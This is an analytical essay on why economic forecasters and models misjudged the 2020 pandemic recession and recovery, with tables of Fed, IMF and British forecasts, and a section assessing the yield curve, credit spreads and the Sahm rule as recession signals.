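Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song took a simpler approach. They estimated their model on the data available on January 31, 2020, and kept its coefficients fixed from then on, though new data still changed the forecasts. The model combines eight monthly series, such as unemployment, industrial production and share prices, with three quarterly ones (GDP, investment and government spending).

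On April 30, the model's median forecast was that second-quarter output would be 4% below its level at the end of 2019. A month later, with April's figures in the data, the forecast was 15% below, and on June 30 it was 12% below. The actual figure was 10%, within the model's 60% range. The last forecast was a nowcast, since the quarter had ended, but it was a good one and came a month before the first official figure.

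The model did much worse on investment. On June 30 it estimated that investment had fallen 22%, but the actual fall was 9%. Even the most optimistic end of its forecast range was a fall of 16%. In past recessions, industrial production and employment had fallen this far only when firms also expected years of weak sales. A firm that expects to reopen in two months has less reason to cancel a factory that will last for decades. Ho argues that forecasters could have known this in advance, because many people already expected a short recession.

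The forecast ranges were also too narrow. The model's forecast moved from 4% below to 15% below in a month with no change in its coefficients, so the April 30 forecast must have given May's news almost no probability.

Schorfheide and Song also tried estimating the model with the later data. They got unreasonable coefficients and poor forecasts, as Lenza and Primiceri had.

### A new shock, and data on the virus

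In another repair, Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti added a separate COVID-19 shock to the usual ones and assumed that it explained everything unexpected in March and April 2020. The model then needs a path for the new shock in later months and a rule for how long its effects last.

Primiceri and Tambalotti assumed in their main scenario that the shock would be close to zero from about January 2021, which was too optimistic about the virus. They also assumed that its effects would fade as slowly as those of ordinary shocks, which proved too pessimistic about the economy. The second mistake mattered more, and the rapid recovery in unemployment and consumer spending was outside even their 95% ranges.

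Ho thinks the two should have allowed for some chance that the effects would fade faster. The ranges would then have been wider and would have better reflected the debate at the time. Forecasters can also replace the assumed path with an epidemic model's forecast, as Felipe Meza did for Mexico.

Serena Ng later tested how much of the turmoil the virus could explain. Ng's factor model covers more than a hundred economic and financial series and adds the growth in COVID-19 cases or hospital admissions, set to zero before the pandemic. Ng estimated the factors twice, first with data through February 2020 and then with data through December. If the pandemic had changed how the series move together, the two sets of factors should differ.

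The factors were largely the same in the two versions. The main one was almost identical, and each of the others had a correlation of at least 0.65 between versions. Once Ng had allowed for the virus, the remaining shocks were about as large as in the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09. Carriero and co-authors, who left the virus out, had found uncertainty at about three times its peak in the 2007–09 recession. Ho (2021), in *How Macroeconomic Forecasters Adjusted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, writes that the economy seemed to have suffered one new shock while its usual ones behaved much as before.

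But Ng removed part of the turmoil from the data before running the test. The model uses different averages for the periods before and after March 2020 and a separate term for March itself. Ng also had data through December, enough to estimate how hospital admissions relate to spending. Nobody had those data in April 2020, so a forecaster who added case counts to a model then would have had to guess their effect.

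### Borrowing from 2008

Claudia Foroni, Massimiliano Marcellino and Dalibor Stevanović tried two ways of using the financial crisis to adjust forecasts for 2020. Giving quarters from the 2007–09 recession more weight when estimating the model made little difference. Adding the model's errors from that recession to its forecasts for 2020 changed those forecasts a great deal.

The one-variable model from earlier sections shows how the second adjustment works. Growth was −2.1% in the third quarter of 2008, which gives a forecast of 0.9% for the fourth. Actual growth was −8.5%, so the forecast error was −9.4 points. Growth of −5% in early 2020 gives a forecast of −0.1% for the second quarter. Adding the 2008 error lowers that forecast to −9.5%.

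Using data available in April 2020, Foroni and co-authors forecast output growth of about −10% for the second quarter and −5% for the third, at annual rates. Ho gives the outcomes as −33% and +38%. The adjustment moved the second-quarter forecast in the right direction, but less than a third of the way. It made the third-quarter forecast worse, because output kept falling for months after the crash of 2008 but rebounded at once in 2020. For investment, they forecast an initial fall of 25% at an annual rate, close to the actual 27%, but wrongly expected the weakness to last.

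Other economists used data from natural disasters, which are at least sudden and short. Sydney Ludvigson, Sai Ma and Ng predicted industrial production relatively well, but predicted unemployment claims and service jobs poorly. Daniel Aaronson and co-authors used the link between Google searches and unemployment claims during recent hurricanes to nowcast claims in the pandemic, with some success. Hurricanes are a reasonable model for layoffs but a poor one for a national shutdown, because they close shops in one region for only a few days.

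Ho's general advice is to build such doubts into the model as probabilities. A forecaster who thinks the new recession will be deeper and shorter than the last can express this as a range of possible values and use the incoming data to narrow it. That sounds right, but someone still has to choose the range, and in April 2020 a sensible one would have been extremely wide.

### The Federal Reserve's DSGE models

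The Federal Reserve's *2020 Memos* include quarterly updates on the forecasts of four DSGE models inside the Federal Reserve System. The updates are all titled *System DSGE Project Forecasts* and are by Sill (2020) for March, Del Negro (2020) for June, Ferroni, Fisher and Melosi (2020) for September, and Sill (2020) for December. The table shows the models' forecasts of growth from the last quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2020, in percent.

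| Model | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Governors | 1.8 | −3.3 | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| New York | 1.4 | −6.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| Philadelphia | 2.2 | −3.1 | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| Chicago | 1.5 | −12.4 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| Median of the four | 1.7 | −4.8 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Fed staff's own forecast | 2.1 | −7.1 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

The quarterly figures BEA published at the time compound to a fall of 2.4%, which later revisions have reduced to about 1%. In March, the Philadelphia model made no explicit allowance for the virus, while the New York and Chicago forecasts included an early assessment of it that lowered them only slightly. All four models' 68% ranges lay well above the outcome.

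The June median was much closer to the outcome than the staff's forecast. But this is hardly a success for the models, because their economists had supplied the most important number, second-quarter growth. Philadelphia entered −36%, based on a private firm's forecast and its staff's judgement, and Chicago entered −30%. The models predicted only what would follow, and their forecasts differed by more than nine points.

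New York's economists added demand and supply shocks that last only a short time, much as Primiceri and Tambalotti had added a COVID-19 shock. They then ran three scenarios and chose the weights with an eye to the probabilities in the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

- a temporary shutdown, with growth of about −4.5% and a weight of 60%
- a shutdown followed by an ordinary recession, with about −6.5% and 25%
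- a lasting shortage of demand, with about −12% and 15%

The weighted average is about −6.1%. Without the third scenario it would have been −5.1%, still too low. By September the shortage of demand had not appeared, and the economists replaced that scenario with one for a second wave of infections.

Chicago's economists instead used a special version of a shock already in their model, a sudden preference for safe and easily sold assets. They gave it its own size and made it fade fairly quickly. Even so, the model forecast that growth would resume only in the last quarter of the year. The top of its 68% range was −10.4%, eight percentage points below the outcome. Three months later the forecast had risen by ten percentage points.

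The collapse also led the models to produce extreme estimates of the natural rate of interest, which is the rate after inflation that would prevail if prices and wages adjusted immediately. This rate is usually within a few percentage points of zero. In June, the Philadelphia model put it at almost 53% for the second quarter, and the Chicago model put it at −22% for the end of the year.

In December, the Chicago model's 68% range for growth in 2020 ran from 0.2% to 0.2%. Its economists had presumably entered an estimate for the fourth quarter as if it were a known figure, which removed all uncertainty from the calculation. The forecast was still wrong by 2.6 percentage points.

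### What has become of the 2020 data

The New York Fed stopped publishing its nowcast in September 2021 because of the volatile data and brought back a rebuilt version two years later. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the new version, which combines several of the repairs above. The size of the shocks can drift, and can also jump to between two and five times normal for a single month. An extra factor, active only from March to September 2020, captures movements that several series shared because of the pandemic. The model can therefore keep 2020 in its data, which go back to 1985.

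The four economists ran the model week by week on the figures available at each date to see how it would have performed. They had hindsight, since nobody in April 2020 could have built a factor that would switch off in September.

| US growth, annual rate | Rebuilt nowcast, final | BEA's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2020 | 0.6% | −4.8% |
| Second | −36.4% | −32.9% |
| Third | 24.9% | 33.1% |
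| Fourth | 3.4% | 4.0% |

The rebuilt model is much closer than the original for the second and third quarters. It still misses the first, by more than GDPNow did. In early May, after the job figures for April, it estimated second-quarter growth at −143.1%. The equations allow this figure, but it is impossible, because an economy that stopped producing would shrink at an annual rate of 100%. The model's 68% range was never more than about 6.5 points wide in the weeks when its estimate was moving by over 100 points.

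The rebuilt model has not been especially accurate since then either. Before the pandemic, its final estimates had a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points, slightly better than the original's 1.2. From late 2020 to early 2023, the typical error was about 2.8 points. For the first quarter of 2022, the model estimated growth of 4.1%, but BEA first reported a fall of 1.4%.

The New York Fed was still publishing the nowcast on August 28, 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)*. If the model's design is the same as in 2023, the pandemic factor is fixed at zero for every month after September 2020. The factor reduces how much the 2020 figures distort current estimates, but it would not switch on again in another pandemic unless someone changed the model.

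## Why was the recovery of 2020 underestimated?

In May 2020, forecasters were still raising their estimates of the damage even though the economy had already begun to recover. Nearly all of them expected a recovery, but for months they underestimated it. The first big surprise came on June 5, when the US government published its job figures for May.

### The May jobs report

The median private forecast for a month that had already ended was a loss of 7.5 million jobs and an unemployment rate of 19.2%, according to the White House's *Trouncing Expectations by 10 Million Jobs, the Labor Market's Comeback Has Begun*. Employers had actually added 2.5 million jobs, 10 million more than forecast, and unemployment had fallen from 14.7% to 13.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* (Beach, 2020).

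Forecasters had relied largely on new claims for unemployment benefits, according to Fox Business' *May's unemployment report was stunning*. Close to 11 million people filed new claims in May. But claims count only people who lose jobs, while the change in employment also depends on how many people find work or return to it.

The Federal Reserve's staff had explained this problem a week earlier, in their May 29 forecast. They noted that Americans had filed 36 million unemployment claims since the end of February, while payroll records showed only 21 million fewer people in work. State offices were still processing old claims, and self-employed people could now apply. The payroll records also suggested that employment might have stopped falling in May or even begun to rise. Even so, the staff forecast a loss of four million jobs in May and a recovery from June. Their May forecast was closer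 than most private forecasts, but still 6.5 million jobs too low.

A measurement error caused some of the surprise in the unemployment rate. Interviewers recorded many laid-off workers as employed but absent, and counting them correctly would have raised May's rate by about three percentage points, to roughly 16%. But it would also have raised April's rate by almost five points, so unemployment would still have fallen. The job count comes from a separate survey of employers, so this mistake doesn't explain the forecast error of ten million jobs.

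### Scoring the American forecasts

The table shows the forecasts the Fed made during the rest of the year. The officials are the 17 governors and regional bank presidents, who each submit a projection. Growth is measured from the last quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2020.

| Forecast | Growth over 2020 | Unemployment, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fed staff, May 29 | −7.1% | 9.3% |
| Fed officials' median, June | −6.5% | 9.3% |
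| Fed staff, July 17 | −5.6% | 8.9% |
| Fed officials' median, September | −3.7% | 7.6% |
| Fed officials' median, December | −2.4% | 6.7% |
| Outcome, figures published in early 2021 | −2.4% | 6.8% |
| Outcome, current figures | About −1% | 6.8% |

The December projection was almost exactly right by the figures of the time, but the year was nearly over by then. In June, officials' growth forecasts had ranged from −10.0% to −4.2% (Federal Reserve, 2020), and even the most optimistic was too low. The Federal Reserve's *Compilation and Summary of Individual Economic Projections* (2020) also shows that these forecasts implied growth at an annual rate of 3.1% to 16.3% in the second half of the year. Actual growth was about 19%.

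The staff's May forecast was worse than their April forecast of a 4.3% fall. States were reopening sooner than the staff had assumed, and the staff thought this would hurt the economy over the year as a whole, because they expected it to cause new outbreaks that would keep people at home in the autumn.

Most of the error in the staff's May forecast for the end of 2020 was already present in their forecast for the second quarter, which was two-thirds over. They expected output to be 13.5% below its end-of-2019 level in the second quarter and 7.1% below it in the fourth. By current figures, the gaps were about 9% and 1%, so the forecast was too low by more than four points for the second quarter and about six for the fourth.

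By July 17, the Federal Reserve staff had corrected much of that mistake. They now estimated that second-quarter output was 10.7% below its earlier level, but they expected it to rise only 5.8% by the fourth quarter. It rose about 9%.

### The IMF's forecasts

The IMF also became too pessimistic in June and was slow to revise its forecasts. The table shows its forecasts of growth in calendar year 2020. The October figures for individual countries come from the St. Louis Fed's *The COVID-19 Recession in Historical Perspective* (2020). The outcomes are rounded current figures, except for the United States.

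| | April | June | October | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −3.0% | −4.9% | −4.4% | About −3% |
| United States | −5.9% | −8.0% | −4.3% | −2.2% |
| Germany | −7.0% | −7.8% | −6.0% | About −4% |
| United Kingdom | −6.5% | −10.2% | −9.8% | About −10% |

For the world as a whole, the IMF's April forecast was more accurate than either of its later ones, even though the IMF had far less information in April. The exception is Britain, where the April forecast was much too optimistic and the IMF was right to cut it.

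Later data revisions make the American error look larger. The first official estimate for 2020 was a fall of 3.5%, less than one percentage point from the October forecast.

### Two British scenarios

British officials published scenarios in the spring of 2020 because they thought a normal forecast was impossible. The first came in April from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the government's budget. That scenario assumed three months of lockdown, then three months of gradual easing. The Bank of England's scenario, published in May, assumed that restrictions would ease between June and September.

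| | OBR, April | Bank of England, May | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, second quarter of 2020 | −35% | −25% | About −20% |
| Output, 2020 | −13% | −14% | About −10% |
| Output, 2021 | +18% | +15% | About +8.5% |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 9% | A little over 5% |

It is fair to judge a scenario against the outcome only where its assumptions held, whereas a forecast has to get its assumptions right too. Britain was locked down for most of the second quarter of 2020, roughly as the OBR's scenario assumed, so its figure of −35% was a mistake about how much a lockdown reduces output. Its growth figure for 2021 is harder to count as a mistake, because the scenario didn't assume the lockdowns that came in November and January.

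Both scenarios had output falling too far and then growing too fast, so Britain doesn't fit the American pattern of a rebound that beat every forecast. The error in unemployment is closer to the American one. In March the government had announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers whom firms kept on their books, and these workers counted as employed. Both institutions knew about the scheme but still expected unemployment to reach about twice its actual peak.

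### New Zealand

In May 2020, New Zealand's Treasury forecast that unemployment would peak at almost 10%. A year after the country's first lockdown, the rate had risen only from 4.2% to 4.9%, according to *Economic forecasting's spectacular failure around COVID-19* (Infometrics, 2021), a forecaster's review of the profession's mistakes.

New Zealand's government paid a 12-week wage subsidy, although many businesses had to stop operating for only five to seven weeks. Its policy of eliminating the virus worked better than almost anyone had hoped. New Zealanders normally spent NZ$5.4 billion a year on foreign travel, and with the borders closed they spent much of that money at home. Forecasters at Infometrics had expected some of this switch, but the amount that went into houses, cars and boats surprised them.

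The low unemployment rate understates the damage. Between mid-March and early June, the number of people on the main benefit for jobseekers rose by almost 46,000, or 32%.

Forecasters could hardly have known in May that New Zealand's strategy of eliminating the virus would work. They had less excuse in October, when life there was mostly back to normal but the IMF still forecast a 6.1% fall in output for 2020. The first official figure was a fall of 2.9%.

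### Most layoffs were temporary

Public data showed by May 8 that most laid-off Americans expected to return to their jobs. In his statement that day, Beach reported that 18.1 million of the 23.1 million unemployed were on temporary layoff. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (2020), a Washington think tank, described this the same day as good news in a terrible set of figures. Goldman Sachs economists also said before the May jobs report that recovery could be faster if job losses remained mostly temporary, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Hiring Rebounds, Defying Forecasts for Surge in Joblessness*.

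Nobody could be sure that employers would call back the workers on temporary layoff, because some businesses, such as restaurants, might close for good. In May, the number on temporary layoff fell by 2.7 million, while the number who had lost their jobs permanently rose by about 300,000. Even at that pace, the remaining 15.3 million would take at least six months to return, and most economists doubted that such job growth would last, according to Fortune's *5 key takeaways from a surprising jobs report* (2020). The number on temporary layoff then fell at almost exactly that pace until September, when it was 4.6 million.

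The Fed's staff expected more of the layoffs to become permanent than did. In July 2020 they predicted that permanent job losers would make up about as large a share of the labor force at the end of the year as at the worst point after the 2008 crisis. The actual share was about half that. Overestimating permanent job losses seems to be the best-supported explanation for the errors in job forecasts, though forecasters had at least the basic fact in time, that most layoffs were reported as temporary.

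### Government support

Government aid more than replaced the wages that Americans lost in the spring. At annual rates, wages and salaries fell by over $1 trillion between February and April, while government payments to households rose by about $3 trillion in April alone. Households saved a third of their income that month, which left many of them with money to spend later.

Government aid was clearly a major reason for the recovery, but it explains less well why forecasters underestimated the recovery, because they knew about the aid. Congress had passed the main law in March, and the Fed's staff included it in their forecasts. The staff even overestimated further aid. In May they expected another $500 billion in the third quarter, and in July they expected $1 trillion by the end of that month. Congress didn't pass another large package until late December, and output still recovered faster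 than the staff had forecast.

Forecasters may have underestimated how much each dollar of aid would boost the economy. In July the staff raised their estimate of the boost from the March law because unemployment benefits had paid out more than they expected. They had also expected families to save more of the money.

### People and firms adapted

The Fed's staff admitted in July that social distancing had affected construction, manufacturing and car sales less than they had expected. People who couldn't go to restaurants or on vacation bought goods instead, and by June Americans were spending as much on goods as before the pandemic. Spending on services such as hotels and flights had recovered much less.

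Forecasts of housing investment, for example, were far too low. In May, the staff expected it to fall at an annual rate of 24% in the third quarter. In July, after estate agents had begun to show homes by video and permits for new houses had jumped, they changed this to a rise of 8.5%. The first official estimate was a rise of about 59%.

Forecasters could have known little of this in May. There were hints, such as cell phone data showing that restaurant visits had begun to rise even before states allowed indoor dining. But predicting a boom in house building from such hints would have taken a good guess.

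### Vaccines came early

In May, the Fed's staff assumed that an effective vaccine would appear in the autumn of 2021. They considered this optimistic because the polio vaccine had taken seven years. American regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020.

Vaccines came too late to explain the rebound in the third quarter of 2020, when none had yet reported its main trial results, but they can help explain the forecast errors for the following year. The staff's May forecast put unemployment at 5.7% at the end of 2021, and the median Fed official in June expected 6.5%, but it fell to about 4%. Forecasters could not have known when vaccines would arrive, although one of the Fed's economists warned in June that the assumed date might be too pessimistic.

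### Were forecasters expecting another 2009?

After the recession of 2007–09, American unemployment took until 2016 to return to its earlier level. Forecasters may simply have expected another slow recovery in 2020, and some statistical models did assume that unemployment would fall as slowly as in the past.

The Fed's staff did not underestimate the recovery. Stacey Tevlin told the policy committee that their forecast was much closer to the quick recovery that began in 1982, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on June 9–10, 2020* (2020). She said this was because banks were in better shape than in 2008 and the government and the Fed had acted fast.

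At the same meeting, Beth Anne Wilson compared the staff's forecasts for other countries with 130 years of economic disasters, mostly from the world wars, the Great Depression and the influenza of 1918. For advanced economies, the forecast was near the optimistic end of the outcomes that had followed such disasters. Wilson took this as a sign that these economies were more likely to do worse than forecast than to do better.

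Still, the staff's forecasts included an extra drag, called "recessionary dynamics", for the pessimism and tight credit that usually make downturns worse. They made it larger in May. Spending in a normal recession is weak because people have lost income or confidence, but much of the weakness in April 2020 came from closed shops, which could reopen in a day. Wilson mentioned this difference in June, so forecasters knew about it, but they had no similar recession from which to measure its effect.

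### The direction was right and the size was wrong

Forecasters nearly always predict a quick recovery, and they are usually right. An and Loungani had consensus forecasts for 151 recessions. In 144 of them, the forecast made in April of the recession year predicted growth the following year, and it was right in 103 of those cases, or 72%. In a 2020 VoxEU column, the two economists say the consensus is right about 70% of the time.

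The strategy worked again after the 2020 downturn. In April 2020, the IMF and the consensus forecast both predicted that each of 12 large economies would grow in 2021, and all 12 did.

This is compatible with underestimating the rebound, because An and Loungani's main test checks only whether forecasts got the direction right. The Fed staff's May 29 forecast lists 14 outside forecasts for American growth in the third quarter, ranging from 2% to 30% at an annual rate. Output grew at a rate of 34.9%, so all 14 had the right direction but were too low.

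Past forecast errors would have been a poor guide to the size of the recovery. In An and Loungani's larger set of 436 recessions, growth in the year after a recession began was on average 1.9 percentage points lower than the IMF had forecast in April of the recession's first year. The two economists therefore urged governments in 2020 to prepare for a second year of recession. That was sensible advice about risk, but lowering the American forecast for 2021 to allow for past optimism would have made it less accurate.

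### Did forecasters ignore the evidence?

Some critics think forecasters had the information they needed but didn't use it. The Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Employment Jumps 2.5 Million in May, as Unemployment Falls to 13.3 Percent* argues that the job gains should not have surprised anyone, since many businesses had already reopened. The Independent Institute's *How Did Forecasters Get the Pandemic Economy So Wrong?* (2020) argues that the stock market and GDPNow were both better guides than the consensus, and that forecasters who revise in the same direction month after month are resisting the facts. In the Wall Street Journal's survey, the average forecast for third-quarter growth rose from 1.2% in March to 28.5% in October.

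The criticism of the May jobs forecast seems fair, given the payroll records and the number of temporary layoffs. The other criticisms are less convincing. The Journal's figures partly reflect arithmetic, because an economy that has fallen further has more room to rebound. In March, forecasters expected only a small fall, so they had no reason to predict a large rise. GDPNow covers only the current quarter, so in May it could not help forecast the third. Share prices did recover early, but they don't translate into a growth rate, and they also depend on interest rates, which the Fed had just cut to nearly zero.

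Timely data could also mislead. In July, the Fed's staff saw that card spending had been flat since mid-June and that job postings had fallen, so they cut their forecast for growth in the second half of the year from 15% to 12% at an annual rate. They expected private employers to add 700,000 jobs that month, but the first official figure was about 1.5 million.

The usual defence of the forecasts is that nobody knew what the virus would do. The Infometrics economist makes this argument for New Zealand, where forecasters had to guess how long the lockdown would last and whether there would be others. It is a good argument there, because the epidemic turned out much better than people feared.

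Excessive pessimism about the epidemic doesn't explain why the Fed's staff underestimated the US recovery, because the epidemic turned out worse than they had assumed. Their May forecast allowed for local outbreaks but no large second wave. By July, cases had exceeded that assumption, and a much larger wave followed in the winter. Yet output regained its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021. The staff had not expected this until early 2022, even without a second wave. If they had known in May how many people would catch the virus, they would probably have forecast an even weaker recovery.

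## Do the yield curve and other warning signals work better?

The term spread, which is the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate, has often given more warning of an American recession than panels of professional forecasters have. When the spread is negative, the yield curve is inverted. The curve inverted before most American recessions of the past half-century. But in late 2022 it began its deepest inversion since the early 1980s, which lasted about two years, and no recession followed.

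### Why the spread might foretell a recession

Short-term interest rates largely follow the central bank's decisions. When it raises rates to fight inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive and spending weakens over the following quarters. Long-term rates usually rise less, so the gap between the two shrinks before the economy slows. An inverted curve may also do some harm itself by making new loans less profitable for banks, which borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term ones.

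In *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, Estrella and Mishkin (1996) argue that investors' expectations also matter. A ten-year rate is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over ten years, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money. Suppose the three-month rate is 5%, and investors expect it to stay there for a year and then average 3% for nine years. The expected average over ten years is 3.2%, so with a term premium of 0.5 points, the ten-year rate is 3.7% and the spread is −1.3 points.

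An inverted curve therefore usually means that investors expect rate cuts. Central banks cut rates in recessions, but also after a burst of inflation has passed, and the spread looks the same in both cases. The spread also depends on the premium. If investors in the example wanted a premium of 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the spread would be only −0.3, even though they expected the same cuts.

### Turning a spread into a probability

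Economists usually convert the spread into a probability with a probit model. The New York Fed (2025) publishes readings from a version that uses the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate:

probability of recession twelve months ahead = Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × spread)

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. Φ(0) is 50%, and large negative numbers give probabilities close to zero. The bank's economists estimated the two coefficients from data for 1959 to 2009, choosing the values that best fit which months were in recession.

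With a spread of +1.5 points, a fairly normal level, the calculation is

−0.5333 − 0.6330 × 1.5 = −1.483, and Φ(−1.483) ≈ 6.9%

With a spread of −0.5 points, it is

−0.5333 − 0.6330 × (−0.5) = −0.217, and Φ(−0.217) ≈ 41%

In the model, the probability of a recession doesn't jump when the yield curve inverts. It is already 30% at a spread of zero and reaches 50% only at −0.84 percentage points.

The result is the chance that the economy will be in recession in the month one year from now. News reports often describe it as the chance of a recession at any time in the coming year, which should be somewhat higher.

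The model uses interest rates, which, unlike much economic data, are available immediately and are not revised later. Its coefficients come from data that end in 2009, so every reading since then is an out-of-sample forecast.

### The record before 2019

Estrella and Mishkin tested an earlier version of the model on the years 1971 to 1995, using only data from before each forecast. They compared the spread with share prices and with two indexes of leading indicators, which combine series that tend to turn before the economy does.

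The indexes did best for forecasts one quarter ahead. The spread did best from two quarters on, and at six quarters it was the only one of the four with any predictive power. In the first quarter of 1981 the spread averaged −2.18 percentage points, which implied an 86.5% probability of recession a year later, and the economy was in recession by then. In the third quarter of 1994 it averaged +2.74 percentage points, which implied a probability of 0.2%, and no recession came.

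The signal was weaker before the 1990–91 recession, with a probability of 25% a year ahead. Estrella and Mishkin call this relatively strong, because the model usually gave less than 10% in expansions, but anyone waiting for 50% would have missed the recession. They suggest that tight monetary policy contributed less to this recession than to the previous three. If so, the spread works best for recessions that follow a central bank's efforts to reduce inflation.

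The Federal Reserve (2018), using quarterly averages of the same spread, reported that the curve had inverted before five of the previous six recessions. The exception was presumably 1990. Other accounts, such as Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025), credit the curve with correctly predicting every downturn since the 1970s. The curve's record depends partly on which two interest rates are compared, and choosing the pair with the best record makes the signal look more reliable than it is.

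Even a perfect record would be short, and a signal that is right only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of being right five times in a row (0.7⁵). The yield curve also gave an earlier false alarm in 1966, when growth slowed but no recession followed.

The evidence is weaker outside the United States. *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?* (Haubrich, 2020) reviews the research and finds that the curve has been a robust indicator of American recessions since the Second World War. It finds some predictive power in Britain and Germany, and less clear results elsewhere. *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables* (Chinn and Ferrara, 2024) finds that the curve explains particularly little in emerging economies.

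### Compared with professional forecasters

In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams compared forecasts from this kind of model with the probabilities of falling output that panelists gave in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The panelists did better for the current quarter and the next one, when they could use recent news about the economy. The one-variable model did better three and four quarters ahead, and Rudebusch and Williams concluded that the professionals had essentially no ability to predict recessions that early.

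In early 2007 the spread was about −0.5 points, so the model put the probability of a recession in early 2008 at about 41%. The 2007–09 recession had begun by then, but as late as November 2007 most of NABE's panel of business economists thought a recession unlikely.

Rudebusch and Williams found this puzzling because the research on the yield curve was well known and anyone could look up the spread. One possible reason is that each inversion comes with a plausible argument for ignoring it. In March 2006, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke said he did not think the flat curve signaled a significant slowdown, partly because the term premium was unusually low.

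Coe and Vahey (2025) extended the test to the end of 2023 in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*. They found that the spread and a measure of financial conditions still performed relatively well at the survey's longer horizons. But a forecast for late 2023 made a year earlier uses the spread from late 2022, when the three-month measure had only just inverted, so their test ends before most of the false alarm.

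### Credit spreads

Credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with the government, widen when lenders fear defaults or become less willing to take risks. In 2012 Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek split these spreads into a part that reflects companies' expected defaults and a remainder, which they called the excess bond premium. The remainder provided most of the power to predict economic activity, so the warning seems to come from lenders' attitude to risk.

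Credit spreads tend to give a later warning than the yield curve. In 2008 they didn't jump until the recession was nearly a year old. In January 2020 they gave no warning. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020) describe them as little changed since December, although investors had begun to worry about the coronavirus.

### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule uses only the unemployment rate. By this rule, a recession has probably begun when the average rate of the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for sending households money automatically at the start of a recession.

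The rule detects recessions but doesn't forecast them. In ten of the eleven recessions between 1953 and 2020, unemployment crossed the threshold after the recession began, typically three months later. The exception was 1960, when it crossed five months before the recession began. Unemployment figures also come out a few days after the month ends, which adds to the delay.

That is still much faster than the official announcement. The rule signaled a recession with the figures for February 2008, almost nine months before NBER announced that one had begun. In 2020 it was too slow to help. The indicator crossed the threshold only with April's figures, which the government published on May 8, and April was the recession's last month.

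Sahm chose the threshold knowing which recessions it would catch, so the rule's long record before 2019 is not a test. The rule has had only two tests since then. In 2020 it was obvious without an indicator that the economy was in trouble, and the 2024 signal was a false alarm.

### Did the yield curve predict the recession of 2020?

The yield curve was inverted from May to early October 2019, according to *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, a 2020 Boston Fed paper. In July, the New York Fed's model put the probability of a recession at 33%, FXStreet (2019) reported. A recession began in February 2020, nine months after the inversion started, which is a normal delay.

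But the warning had faded by the Federal Reserve's meeting of January 28–29, 2020. According to the minutes, officials noted that the likelihood of a recession over the next year, based on models using financial market data, "had fallen notably in recent months". The yield curve was no longer inverted, share prices had risen, and trade tensions had eased. The same paragraph of the minutes lists the coronavirus as a new risk to world growth.

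The case for counting the 2019 inversion as a success is that the yield curve only gives the odds of a recession and was never meant to identify the cause. An inverted curve may show that an economy is so vulnerable that a shock it would otherwise survive could push it into recession. There were some signs of weakness in the January minutes. Industrial production was lower than a year earlier, and business investment was falling.

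But the shock of 2020 would have caused a recession in almost any economy. Output fell that year in nearly every rich country, whatever the shape of its yield curve, and it fell in the United States even though unemployment had been at a 50-year low. Investors in the summer of 2019 could not have known about the virus, which had not yet been identified.

The timing was also wrong. The model looks twelve months ahead, so its signals from the inverted months, May to October 2019, applied to May to October 2020, when the economy was already recovering. For March and April 2020, the worst months, the model used spreads from a year earlier, which were slightly above zero, and gave a recession probability of about 27%.

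Calling the 2019 warning a false alarm would be equally unfair. Without the pandemic, a recession might have begun later in 2020, or that year's interest rate cuts might have prevented one. The pandemic made it impossible to find out, so the fairest choice is to leave the episode out of the record.

### The recession that did not come

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates quickly in March 2022 to bring down the highest inflation in 40 years. In July the ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate and stayed there for a long period, and by then the Conference Board's index of leading indicators had dropped more than 3% from its peak, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Three years with five reliable recession signals* (2025). Official figures at the time showed output had fallen for two quarters in a row. At the end of October the ten-year rate fell below the three-month rate too.

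Most economists came to expect a recession. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of one within a year at 63% on average. In December, 85% of the academic economists surveyed by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School expected one by the end of 2023. Economists surveyed by the personal finance company Bankrate gave average odds as high as 65% during the rate increases, according to My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market's 'Great Freeze'* (2026). Many of these economists were presumably watching the yield curve, so the surveys were not independent of it.

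The SPF's median forecast was still for slight growth in 2023, even though many economists thought a recession more likely than not. The episode also counts against the idea that forecasters are too afraid of a false alarm to predict a recession.

The American economy grew by nearly 3% in 2023 and again in 2024. The table compares the four latest inversions, using the New York Fed's coefficients with approximate monthly spreads.

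| Period of inversion | Lowest spread (points) | Highest probability | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | −0.7 | 46% | Recession from March 2001 |
| 2006–07 | −0.5 | 41% | Recession from December 2007 |
| 2019 | −0.4 | 39% | Recession from February 2020, caused by a pandemic |
| 2022–24 | −1.7 | 71% | No recession |

The strongest of the four signals was the false alarm. A probability cut-off of 50% would have missed all three recessions and then raised a false alarm, while a cut-off of 35% would have caught all three, also with one false alarm.

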